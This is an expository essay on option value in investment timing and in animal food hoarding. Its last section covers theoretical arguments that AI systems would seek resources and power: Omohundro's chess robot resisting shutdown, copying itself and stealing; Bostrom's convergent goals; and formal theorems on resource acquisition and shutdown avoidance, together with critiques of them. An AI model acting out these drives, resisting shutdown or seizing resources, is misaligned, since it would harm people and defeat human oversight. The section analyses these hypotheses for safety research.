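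A firm can also wait too long. When V is 100, a plan to build when V reaches 200 is worth 25, but plans to build at 150 or at 300 are each worth only 22.2. A firm that follows the best plan from this starting point has a 50% chance of never building.

### Why more uncertainty means a longer wait

With r and δ still at 4%, greater volatility raises both the threshold and the value of the right to build.

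| Volatility | Threshold as a multiple of cost | Value of the right when V and I are both 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 25 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 36 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 45 |

McDonald and Siegel explain that a firm that hasn't yet built loses no more from a very large fall in V than from a moderate one, because it wouldn't build in either case. But it gains more from a very large rise. Greater volatility makes both very large rises and very large falls more likely, so it makes the right to build more valuable. This is compatible with Bernanke's point about bad news, because a firm that has already built also gains from the large rise. Its only disadvantage compared with a firm that waited is that it also suffers the large fall.

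The cost of waiting, δ, matters as much as volatility. At 20% volatility, a firm should build once the project is worth 1.39 times its cost if δ is 8% instead of 4%, but should wait until it is worth 3.41 times its cost if δ is 2%. If δ is zero, the firm never builds.

Greater uncertainty doesn't always lengthen the wait. When investors dislike risk and the project tends to do well at the same times as the stock market, more volatility raises the return they demand, and McDonald and Siegel found that this can outweigh volatility's direct effect of lengthening the wait. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that uncertainty may also lead a firm to start sooner on a project that takes years to finish, if the firm can abandon it before completion. A firm that waits risks having nothing to sell when prices are high, while one that starts can limit its losses by abandoning the project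 if prices are low.

The learn-first inequality shows that waiting can have value, but not how much value it has or when to stop waiting. Answering those questions for a firm that can invest at any moment took a theory of random motion in continuous time and a way to solve for the unknown boundary between waiting and investing. McDonald and Siegel could use existing tools. They note that their simplest case is formally the same as an option on a dividend-paying share that never expires, a problem Paul Samuelson and Henry McKean had already solved. If the opportunity expires on a known date, there is usually no exact formula, so analysts approximate the answer numerically.

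The answer also depends on facts that can't be derived mathematically. Someone who knows only mathematics can prove that the threshold is β/(β − 1) times the cost, but needs price data to learn that σ is closer to 20% than 2%.

### Rivals who may act first

A firm can wait only if the opportunity will still be there. Myers had already observed that real options have value only where there is some market power, adjustment cost or other imperfection, since a perfectly competitive market in long-run equilibrium offers no investments with a positive NPV. Pindyck accepted that a firm must sometimes invest quickly to forestall a competitor, but thought delay was at least feasible in most cases.

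McDonald and Siegel represented rivals as a tendency for V to fall each year, or as a chance that it suddenly drops to zero. They showed that the chance of a sudden drop has the same effect as raising the discount rate by the same amount. In the example with 20% volatility and no expected growth, an 8% yearly chance of losing the opportunity lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to 1.5, and a 20% chance lowers it to 1.33, so the firm still waits for V to exceed the cost.

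These rivals arrive by chance, whereas real competitors watch the same prices and enter when entry looks profitable. John Leahy analysed this case in 1993 for an industry of many small firms and found that each firm should enter at the same price as one that ignored its rivals. The example above shows why. Suppose a factory costs 100 and its yearly income fluctuates with 20% volatility and no expected growth. An owner who expects no rivals values an income of 8 at 8/0.04 = 200, and so enters when income reaches 8. If every firm does this, new factories open whenever income reaches 8 and keep it from rising further. With that ceiling, a factory earning 8 is worth only 100, the same as its cost. A firm that entered earlier, at an income of 6, would get a factory worth 93.75 and lose money.

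Competition therefore removes the profit from both waiting and entering early, and the threshold does not change. Firms wait until V, calculated by projecting the factory's current income forward, is twice the cost, which is the point at which NPV reaches zero once the calculation allows for future entry.

In 2002, Steven Grenadier studied industries with a few large firms, each of which knows that its new capacity will lower the price of everything it sells. He found that competition quickly erodes the value of the option to wait. In his model, if a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.5%, two competing firms invest when new capacity is worth 1.5 times its cost, after allowing for future expansion, while ten firms invest when it is worth only 1.07 times its cost.

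Critics have argued both that competition reduces the value of waiting by more than this and that it reduces it by less. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen argued in 2009 that firms in Grenadier's model cannot respond to one another's expansions, so none can build early to discourage a rival. Allowing this would make waiting even less attractive. Robert Novy-Marx argued in 2007 that firms differ in size and in what they give up by investing, as when a developer has to demolish one building to put up another. These differences preserve some of the value of waiting even with many competitors.

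The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether firms share it. *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1992) separates shocks that affect a whole industry from those that affect a single firm. Good news for the industry attracts entrants who compete the gains away, while bad news leaves existing firms with their losses. Good news that affects only one firm attracts fewer imitators. Competition therefore weakens the claim that a firm profits by keeping its options open, but it does not restore the rule that a firm should build whenever today's income, projected forward, would cover the cost.

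### Whether firms invest this way

In theory, uncertainty can either raise or reduce investment. A firm that can freely hire workers when prices rise and lay them off when prices fall gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall, so uncertainty can make its machines more profitable on average. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, by John Leahy and Toni Whited, compared the competing theories using a panel of American manufacturing firms. Leahy and Whited found that investment fell when uncertainty rose, as the irreversibility theory predicts. They found no sign that uncertainty raised investment, or that it affected investment through the risk premium investors demand.

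In 2007, Nicholas Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen tested the more specific prediction that, if uncertainty makes firms cautious, they should respond less to a change in demand when they are more uncertain. Among British manufacturers, a move from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved investment's first-year response to demand.

Neither study could observe the individual projects that firms postponed. Ryan Kellogg came closer in 2014 with records of oil wells in Texas. Drilling a well is irreversible, and the prices of options on oil show how volatile traders expect the oil price to be. Kellogg calculated how much a firm following the theory would cut its drilling when expected volatility rose, and found that companies cut theirs by about that much. This is strong evidence for the size of the predicted effect as well as its direction, but it comes from an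 industry in which the price is public and analysts can measure its volatility unusually well.

Firms that face more uncertainty may differ in other ways, so Saten Kumar, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Olivier Coibion ran an experiment, published in 2023. They gave randomly chosen managers in New Zealand different information about the economy's prospects and surveyed them again six months later. Managers who became more uncertain because of the information invested less and were less likely to open new facilities. But they also cut prices and lost sales, so caution about irreversible choices may not fully explain why they invested less.

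Few managers seem to make these decisions by calculating an option value. In a survey of 392 American chief financial officers that John Graham and Campbell Harvey published in 2001, about three-quarters said they always or almost always used NPV, and about a quarter said the same of real options. But many firms also require a return well above their cost of capital, and Robert McDonald argued in 2000 that this habit can lead to roughly the right investment decisions. In the example where the interest rate is 4% and the threshold is twice the cost, a project that costs 100 is ready when it yields 8 a year. A manager who rejected anything yielding less than 8% would build at exactly the right time without calculating an option value.

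## Food hoarding in evolutionary biology

Like a manager who follows a rule of thumb, an animal can keep resources for later without calculating what they are worth. Many birds and mammals hide food in autumn and eat it in winter. Biologists call this hoarding, which differs from storing fat because the food is kept outside the body. Some hoarders put all their food in one or a few larders, while others scatter it among many hiding places, often with a single item in each. Nutcrackers hide tens of thousands of nuts a year and can return to the exact places up to a year later, according to *Food hoarding* (Brodin, 2019).

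### Hoarding without reasoning

In the early eighteenth century, Baron von Pernau let a marsh tit loose in a room with a tree in it, kept food from her for half a day and then scattered hemp seeds on a table. She carried off three or four, ate one, hid the others and later fetched them one at a time. Pernau thought this might persuade people that animals have a kind of reason. In *Food Storing in the Paridae*, a review of research on tits and chickadees, Sherry (1989) disagrees, arguing that a bird that "decides" to store a seed needs no more foresight than one that migrates.

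Natural selection can produce the habit instead. Suppose the birds in a forest differ in how readily they hide spare seeds, and chicks tend to take after their parents. If birds that hide more seeds survive more winters, they will leave more chicks, and the habit will spread even though no bird knows what it is for. Sherry and Anthony Vaccarino found some evidence that storing doesn't depend on a plan. They removed the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering places, from a group of black-capped chickadees. The birds kept hiding and searching for seeds as actively as other chickadees, but their searches were no more accurate than chance. The trials lasted only five days, however, so the birds had little time to learn that storing had become useless.

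Biologists worked out when natural selection should make hoarding spread, and their derivations are comparable with the economists'. But hoarding itself is not a further discovery of option value, however many species do it.

### When thieves do better than hoarders

Malte Andersson and John Krebs published the first of these derivations in 1978. They considered animals that store food where others can find it. A thief eats the stored food without the work of storing it, so thieves may leave more offspring than hoarders, and hoarding may die out even if it helps the group.

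Let C be the cost of making a store and G the benefit of eating it in winter. Let p be the chance that the owner recovers it, and q the chance that any particular other member of the group finds it first. The store is then worth pG − C on average to its owner and qG to each of the others. If every animal is equally good at stealing from the rest, what they take from other stores cancels out. A hoarder therefore does better than a member of the same group that never stores anything only if

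(p − q)G > C

Since C is positive, p must be greater than q. Andersson and Krebs concluded that hoarding can evolve in a group only if a hoarder is more likely than others to recover the food it stored. They suggested that an animal could gain this advantage by storing food in an area that others do not use. A good memory would also provide it.

For example, suppose some food is worth 20 to whichever bird eats it, the owner loses 2 by storing it, and each of the owner's flockmates has a 15% chance of finding it.

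| Owner's chance of recovering the food | Owner's average gain, after the cost | Average gain to each flockmate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 45% | 7 | 3 |

The owner does better than its flockmates only if its chance of recovering the food is above 25%, which is 1.67 times theirs. If storing the food meant a loss of 5 instead of 2, the owner would have to be more than 2.67 times as likely as its flockmates to find it.

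Some hoarders would pass the harder test and others might not. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021) report in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* that, in most studies of rodents, a hoarder is only two to four times as likely as other animals to find the food it stored. Hoarders' advantage seems greater in birds. Researchers traced labelled food in feathers and found that willow tits and Siberian jays recovered five to seven times as much of their own stores as thieves did.

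Sherry, Krebs and Richard Cowie tested whether marsh tits return to their own seeds or find them by chance. They gave the birds slightly radioactive sunflower seeds, found where the birds had hidden them, and placed similar seeds in matching spots 10 centimetres and one metre away. The birds' own seeds disappeared after an average of 7.7 daylight hours, compared with 13.5 hours for the nearer seeds and 20.4 for the farther ones. On 93 of 121 occasions, the stored seed disappeared while the one 10 centimetres away remained. Birds searching at random would have taken both equally often.

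### Whether a hoarder needs an advantage

In *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, Smulders (1998) found that hoarding can begin to spread even if owners have no special ability to find their stores. The first row of the table shows how. The owner is no better than its flockmates at finding the food and gains less than they do, but it still gains 1, whereas it would have gained nothing by not storing.

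Andersson and Krebs's inequality compares birds within one flock. If there are many flocks and hoarders are rare, most non-hoarders live in flocks with nothing to steal, so hoarders do better than the average bird. Hoarders gain this advantage more easily in small flocks, where the owner is more likely to be the bird that finds its stored food. Smulders's model predicts a stable mixture of hoarders and thieves, not a population made up entirely of hoarders.

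Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, offered another explanation for hoarding. They found that thieves often take between 2% and 30% of stored food a day, which seems too much for long-term hoarding to be worthwhile. But when the thieves belong to the same species as the owner, they hoard too, so the owner can steal food back. They argued that this system of mutual theft can survive the arrival of animals that steal without storing.

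*Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching*, a 2010 experiment, found that chickadees hide food from their flockmates. When a familiar bird was watching, they chose storage sites out of its sight, and when no bird was watching they used all the sites equally. They would have little reason to do this if theft were harmless overall, so the behavior suggests that owners still lose something to theft, even though stealing food back may reduce their losses.

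Zwolak and colleagues added changes in the food supply. Beech trees produce a huge crop of seeds every few years and much less in between, a pattern called masting. In the model, few mice remain after the lean years, so there are few thieves when the next large crop falls. Each mouse also gathers so many seeds that eating another would hardly increase the number of young it can raise, so it loses little by storing the surplus. Hoarding can then evolve even when owners are only slightly better than other mice at finding their own stores.

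### Dominant and subordinate birds

In a winter flock of tits, high-ranking birds can steal food from low-ranking ones, but low-ranking birds can rarely steal from them. Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001), in *The effect of dominance on food hoarding*, asked how much food birds of each rank should store. In their model, a dominant bird and a subordinate have separate feeding areas, each containing h₀ items of food that neither has stored. The dominant starts the winter in the subordinate's area, where the two compete for the food, and later moves to its own.

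Storing h items also exposes a bird to predators and uses energy. The model represents this by multiplying its success by e^(−kh), where k measures the cost per item. Suppose both birds are equally good at finding the subordinate's stores. The subordinate then eats some fraction a of all the food in its area, and its success is

a(h₀ + h)e^(−kh)

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = 1/k − h₀, if this is positive. The fraction a does not appear in this result, so the subordinate should store the same amount however much the dominant steals. With Brodin and colleagues' values of 0.000025 for k and 10,000 for h₀, it should store 30,000 items. If its area already contained 40,000, it should store none.

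With these values, the dominant's best plan is to store nothing and rely partly on theft. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals do this, so they inferred that real owners must have some advantage in recovering their food. They then let the subordinate recover four times as much of its stores as the dominant could steal. The subordinate's best plan was now to store 31,615 items, and the dominant's was to store 22,943 and spend 79 of the winter's 100 days in its own area. Neither bird could do better by changing its plan alone.

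The effect of a hard winter depends on whether the birds could have anticipated it. If harsh winters are normal, dominant and subordinate birds should both store more, and the dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate. If the winter is harsher than expected, it is too late to store more, and the dominant should spend more time stealing.

The exact quantities depend heavily on k, which is difficult to measure. At the chosen value, storing 30,000 items would by itself kill more than half of the subordinates. If the risk from storing were a hundred times smaller, the formula would give an optimum of almost four million items, more than the birds would have time to store. Brodin and colleagues considered the ratio between the two birds' stores a better prediction to test than either total.

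Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, tested the predictions in a field experiment. They compared the storing rates of dominant and subordinate willow tits as conditions got worse, and found support for all three predictions:

1. The birds stored more as conditions worsened.
2. Subordinates stored at a higher rate than dominants.
3. Dominants increased their storing by a larger proportion than subordinates did.

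The third result is the most informative because many theories would predict that birds store more when food is scarce, but few would predict which birds respond more strongly. Earlier observations were less consistent. Subordinate willow tits stored more than dominants while foraging naturally, but dominants stored more at feeders that were available only briefly, perhaps because they could keep subordinates away.

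### Storing food instead of fat

Small birds need fat to survive a winter night, but extra weight uses energy and makes it harder to escape from predators. In *Why Hoard? The Economics of Food Storing in Tits* (1990), John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and John Krebs showed that hoarding can therefore be worthwhile even over a short period, because a bird can leave its reserves in a tree until it needs them.

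Suppose a bird finds enough food in the morning for the coming night. If it eats the food at once, it carries the extra fat for eight hours, and each hour adds 0.1 percentage points to its risk of being caught by a predator. If it hides the food and eats it in the last hour of daylight, it avoids seven of those hours. Storing is then safer, even if food doesn't become scarcer, as long as theft and the extra flights add less than 0.7 percentage points to the bird's risk of dying.

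Sherry reports that marsh tits collect most of their stored food near the end of the day. Similarly, Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, argues that hoarders can carry less fat than other birds and should avoid excess weight until late afternoon. As the title suggests, however, hoarders do not always gain weight when this reasoning predicts.

### Whether stored food improves survival

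The most direct evidence that hoarding helps animals survive comes from following individuals. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (1995) reports that squirrels that recovered many stored tree seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. Squirrels that spent more time recovering stores lived longer, and females that did so tended to raise more young to weaning over their lifetimes. But the time a female spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether she produced a litter that spring.

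These results fit the theory, but the researchers did not control how much food each squirrel recovered. A healthy squirrel with a good territory might both find more seeds and live longer, even if the seeds had little effect on its survival.

*A prudent hoarder* (Nilsson, Källander and Persson, 1993) measured nutrition in European nuthatches by how fast they regrew feathers. The birds recovered food up to 98 days after hiding it, and long-term hoarding improved their nutrition. Feather growth is only an indirect measure of the risk of starvation, but the improvement helps explain how stored food could keep an animal alive.

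### Why most animals do not hoard

Theft greatly shortens the time a food store lasts. If thieves take the same fraction of the remaining food each day, the losses accumulate as follows.

| Daily loss | Left after 10 days | Left after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1.3% | 88% | 27% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost none |

Sherry reports losses of 20% or more a day from marsh tits' stores. Brodin (1993), in *Low Rate of Loss of Willow Tit Caches May Increase Adaptiveness*, suspected that feeder experiments exaggerate such losses, because birds hide many seeds near the feeder and then search the area intensively. He put fresh seeds into 100 hiding places that willow tits had used and emptied, then tracked the seeds for 126 days. The seeds disappeared at about 1.3% a day, and 20 remained at the end. Because his seeds were easier to see than the originals, he thought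 the true rate might be nearer 0.5%. But a few seeds rotted in spring, and spoilage is presumably a greater problem for food such as insects.

A larder is easier to defend than scattered food. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* (2025) notes that owners often guard larders fiercely, while scattered stores suffer disproportionately from theft. Cao, Wang and colleagues found in *Risk of cache pilferage determines hoarding behavior of rodents and seed fate* (2018) that rodents in a Chinese forest seemed to respond to this difference. The team buried seeds to measure theft and separately tracked tagged seeds that the rodents carried away. In the year with the most theft, rodents put more seeds in larders and recovered scattered seeds sooner. The comparison covered only three years, so another difference between those years could explain the result.

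An owner may also die before it can eat its stored food. Zwolak and colleagues estimate that only 36% of yellow-necked mice survive any four-month period. If a mouse has a 36% chance of living to eat a seed, the seed has to be worth almost three times as much later as it is now to justify storing it, even without theft. In their model, better survival in autumn therefore makes hoarding more worthwhile. Better survival in winter or summer makes it less so, mainly because more animals then compete for the next large crop.

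Finding scattered food may require abilities that are less useful to other animals. The hippocampus makes up about 5% of the forebrain in marsh tits and black-capped chickadees, but about 3% in great tits, which do not hoard. In a later comparison, Brodin describes hoarding tits as specialists in spatial memory and non-hoarding tits as innovative problem solvers. Great tits are larger than other European tits and can push them aside at rich food sources, which may reduce their need for stores. They also live farther south on average, where food may vary less with the seasons. But their range extends far north, so climate can't be the whole explanation.

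### Insurance and option value

Suppose a bird has a spare meal in autumn, when food is plentiful and eating it would be worth only 1. Winter will have one mild month and one severe month, and each is equally likely to come first. The meal will be worth 2 in the mild month and 10 in the severe one.

If the bird had to choose in advance which month to eat its meal, the meal would be worth 6 on average. The gain of 5 over eating it in autumn is insurance against scarcity, because it comes from moving food to a time when the bird may starve. (If the shortage were certain, economists would call this saving.) But if the bird can see what the first month is like before it eats, it can always eat the meal in the severe month, when it is worth 10. The additional 4 is option value, which the bird gains by learning more before it makes the irreversible choice to eat, as in the learn-first inequality.

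Theft can remove the option value without removing the insurance. If a thief has an 80% chance of taking the meal between the two months, keeping it for a severe second month is worth only 2, the same as eating it in a mild first month. The bird can still gain 5 by storing the meal in autumn and eating it in the first month.

Scattering food provides another kind of insurance. Suppose a squirrel needs at least half its nuts to survive, and each hiding place has a 20% chance of being emptied by thieves. If the squirrel keeps all its nuts in one place, its risk of starving is 20%. If it divides them equally among ten places that thieves find independently, the risk is about 0.6%, although it loses the same share of its nuts on average. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) found a possible example in kangaroo rats. They gave the rats dyed food and identified thieves by the dye in their droppings.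 Thieves robbed five of the nine owners, but even those five used at least as much of their own food as any thief did. Scattering may have protected them from losing everything.

Andersson and Krebs's inequality includes no option value, because G is fixed and the animal learns nothing before eating. The dominant bird in Brodin and colleagues' model has an option, because it can wait to see how harsh the winter is before deciding how much to steal. The squirrel and nuthatch studies measured the overall benefit of stored food without separating out the part that came from being able to choose when to eat.

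## Arguments that AI systems would seek resources

Chickadees store seeds because natural selection favoured birds that did. Writers on AI have asked whether a machine, which has no such ancestry, would gather resources simply because it had a goal and could plan. In the best-known example, an AI system has to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the Earth, along with everyone on it, into computers so that it can search for a proof faster. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in their textbook on AI, although Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* gives him only as its possible source.

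The goal in this example is purely mathematical, and all the harm comes from the means. To choose those means, the system must know that the Earth exists and be able to act on it. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026 doesn't count against the example, because Minsky's machine has no goal except the proof and is free to take whatever would help.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself,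 and steal.

His argument that it would seek resources has six steps:

1. The system has a goal, and it takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it.
2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. To improve itself without losing sight of its goals, it has to make them explicit. Goals can conflict, as when a robot could play either chess or checkers, and a utility function settles such conflicts by giving each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
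4. A system that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. A self-improving system will remove this weakness if doing so is not too expensive.
5. For almost any goal, more space, time, matter and usable energy would help to achieve it.
6. An arbitrary goal includes no concern for the people whom the system might harm in getting these things.

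Omohundro concluded that such a system will acquire resources, and will take them from others if that works best. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), his later statement of the argument, a chess robot has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and lessons. The robot also has a reason to acquire resources early, because they will be useful for longer and it can keep rivals from getting them first.

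Step 1 assumes that the system acts in the world at large. An ordinary chess program chooses among moves on a board, so its plans contain only chess moves, however far ahead it searches. Omohundro's robot can choose any action that would help it play chess, and it has enough knowledge of computers and money to identify those actions.

In step 4, the system becomes an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro illustrates the weakness of circular preferences with someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. She will keep driving in a circle, using up time and fuel without improving her position. Competition removes such flaws only where competitors have found a way to exploit them, but Omohundro thought a self-improving system would look for all of them before anyone did.

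Tarsney's theorems assume that agents maximise expected utility, but Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses would make every highly optimised system do so. Even if it would, step 5 needs separate support. The traveller wastes her fuel only if she doesn't enjoy the drive, and an agent that nobody can exploit might still have a utility function for which extra matter and energy are useless.

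### Bostrom's version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) left out the steps about self-improvement. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. We therefore can't infer a system's final goal from its intelligence.

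Bostrom thinks that some things are useful for so many goals that we can predict some of an AI system's behaviour without knowing its goals, especially if it is intelligent enough to notice what would help. He lists surviving, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On his account, an agent seeks resources because it has worked out that they would be useful. His prediction therefore depends on what the agent can work out about its own situation, whereas a bird can hoard food without any such reasoning.

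### Taking resources from places that don't matter

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions. An agent has a stock of resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources it sends there. It scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

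Some plans for a region pay for themselves, returning whatever resources they use and producing more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch" and give the example of solar panels, which eventually repay the energy it took to make them. They prove three theorems about a region whose state makes no difference, or not much difference, to the agent:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
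2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.
3. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

Suppose an agent runs a factory next to a forest. The factory's output will be worth 10 without timber from the forest and 14 with it, and harvesting yields at least as many resources as it uses. The agent will harvest some timber if it is indifferent to the forest, or if the best and worst states of the forest differ in value by 3 to the agent. If they differ by 5, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may leave the forest alone.

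These theorems show that the agent takes some resources, which is much weaker than showing that it takes all of them. For the stronger conclusion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

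Suppose one such region contains 000 and a region to which the agent is indifferent contains 101. If the agent left the second region alone, it would have to burn one of the three 0s to change another, and the first region would end up with a single 1. If it burns all of the second region, it can turn the first into 111. More generally, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region that doesn't matter to the agent. Anyone living in a region that does matter would fare little better, because the agent burns nearly every bit that it doesn't set to 1.

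Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer people who thought such fears preposterous. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They replied that having plenty of energy elsewhere is no reason to leave the Earth's energy unused. Machines would have reason to leave it only if collecting it took more energy than it provided, and every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more resources than force would.

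However, the agent in this model can always find the best plan, and it stands outside the environment it acts on. Burning a bit always works and provokes no one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on approximations, so the model can't show when such a system would start to seek resources. They also mention Herbert Simon's suggestion to build agents that accept any plan above a set standard instead of looking for the best one. They doubt that this would be safe, because an agent could meet the standard by building another powerful agent to do the work.

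### Nine outcomes against one

An agent in the toy universe takes resources because they help with a goal we have specified. To predict the behaviour of a system whose goal we don't know, we also need to know roughly how many goals resources would help with. The usual method is to draw the goal at random.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two branches. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a further choice among nine. We draw a utility for each of the ten outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is on the second branch with probability 9/10, and the agent takes that branch to reach it. With n outcomes on the second branch, the probability is n/(n + 1).

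This assumes that an attempt to take the wide branch always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, that failure is worth 0, and that the other utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best of the n outcomes on the wide branch is worth M, trying for it is worth pM on average. The single outcome is worth less than pM with probability pM. Since M averages n/(n + 1), the agent tries for the wide branch with probability pn/(n + 1).

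| Outcomes on the wide branch | Chance of choosing it if it is safe | With a 20% risk of failure | With a 50% risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% | 45% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% | 49.5% |

Having more options makes the agent willing to accept some risk, but no number of options makes it likely to accept an even chance of the worst result. The effect of having more options also depends on the agent valuing the outcomes independently. If it regards the nine outcomes as equivalent, the wide branch amounts to a single option, and the probability that the agent chooses it falls back to 50% even when the branch is safe.

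### Symmetry and shutdown

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, extended this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines where it goes next, possibly with some randomness. Each state s brings a reward R(s). A reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. V\*(s) is the largest total that the agent can expect if it starts in s, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that achieves this total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

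POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average E is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

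These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose going left shuts the agent down, and going right lets it settle permanently in either A or B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and A or B gets it in the other four, so going right is better in four of the six.

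In the proof, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A turns any assignment of rewards that makes going left better into one that makes going right better. No two assignments become the same one after the exchange, so the assignments that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. The same argument works in larger environments if they have the symmetry that the theorems require, which means that the possibilities after one action include a copy of the possibilities after the other, with the states relabelled in pairs.

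For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the symmetry is easier to find. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could remain forever, because there are usually other places to settle. Shutdown is one such state, so the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but shuffle the rewards, avoiding the ghosts is still best for most of the resulting goals, because dying leads to a single final screen while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities.

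The result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 0, only the next state matters, and an agent with random rewards is as likely to go left as right. Even for patient agents, Turner and colleagues found an environment where seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it even when there is no gain under most.

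"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its result about shutdown for optimal policies in finite environments. It only conjectures that powerful agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe depends mostly on this conjecture, which has little support. An agent could avoid shutdown to save whales or help people, and it might not need many resources for that.

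### Comparing sets of lotteries

In Tarsney's theorems, an agent's utility depends only on the final outcome, so they don't require rewards at every step. He represents the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each complete plan gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, so he can compare two situations by the sets of lotteries available in each.

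He allows any distribution of utilities that satisfies three conditions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, every region of possible assignments has a positive probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally. Because he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent, his results are more general than the nine-in-ten calculation, but less precise. When one set contains the other, they establish only that the agent's chance of choosing the larger set is above 50%.

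Real alternatives rarely contain one another, so Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. Having more lotteries is then no longer enough to make a situation more attractive. Suppose an agent can either accept a fixed lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), or choose between two others with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the fixed lottery into the first of the pair, so the pair contains a relabelled copy of the fixed lottery and one more lottery. But an agent will take the fixed lottery if it prefers A to B and one of the pair if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely.

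Tarsney shows that a random agent is again more likely than not to choose the larger set if the relabelled smaller set fits inside it with room to spare in every direction.

### Options that power cannot rank

Many pairs of situations meet none of these conditions, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair and still predict what a random agent is more likely to do. His proof uses two kinds of influence over a lottery, for example one with ten possible outcomes.

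| | Veto one outcome, leaving nine equally likely | Boost one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for whom one outcome is bad and the rest are good | Certain of a good outcome | 91.7% chance of a good outcome |
| Agent for whom one outcome is good and the rest are bad | 11.1% chance of the good outcome | 25% chance of the good outcome |

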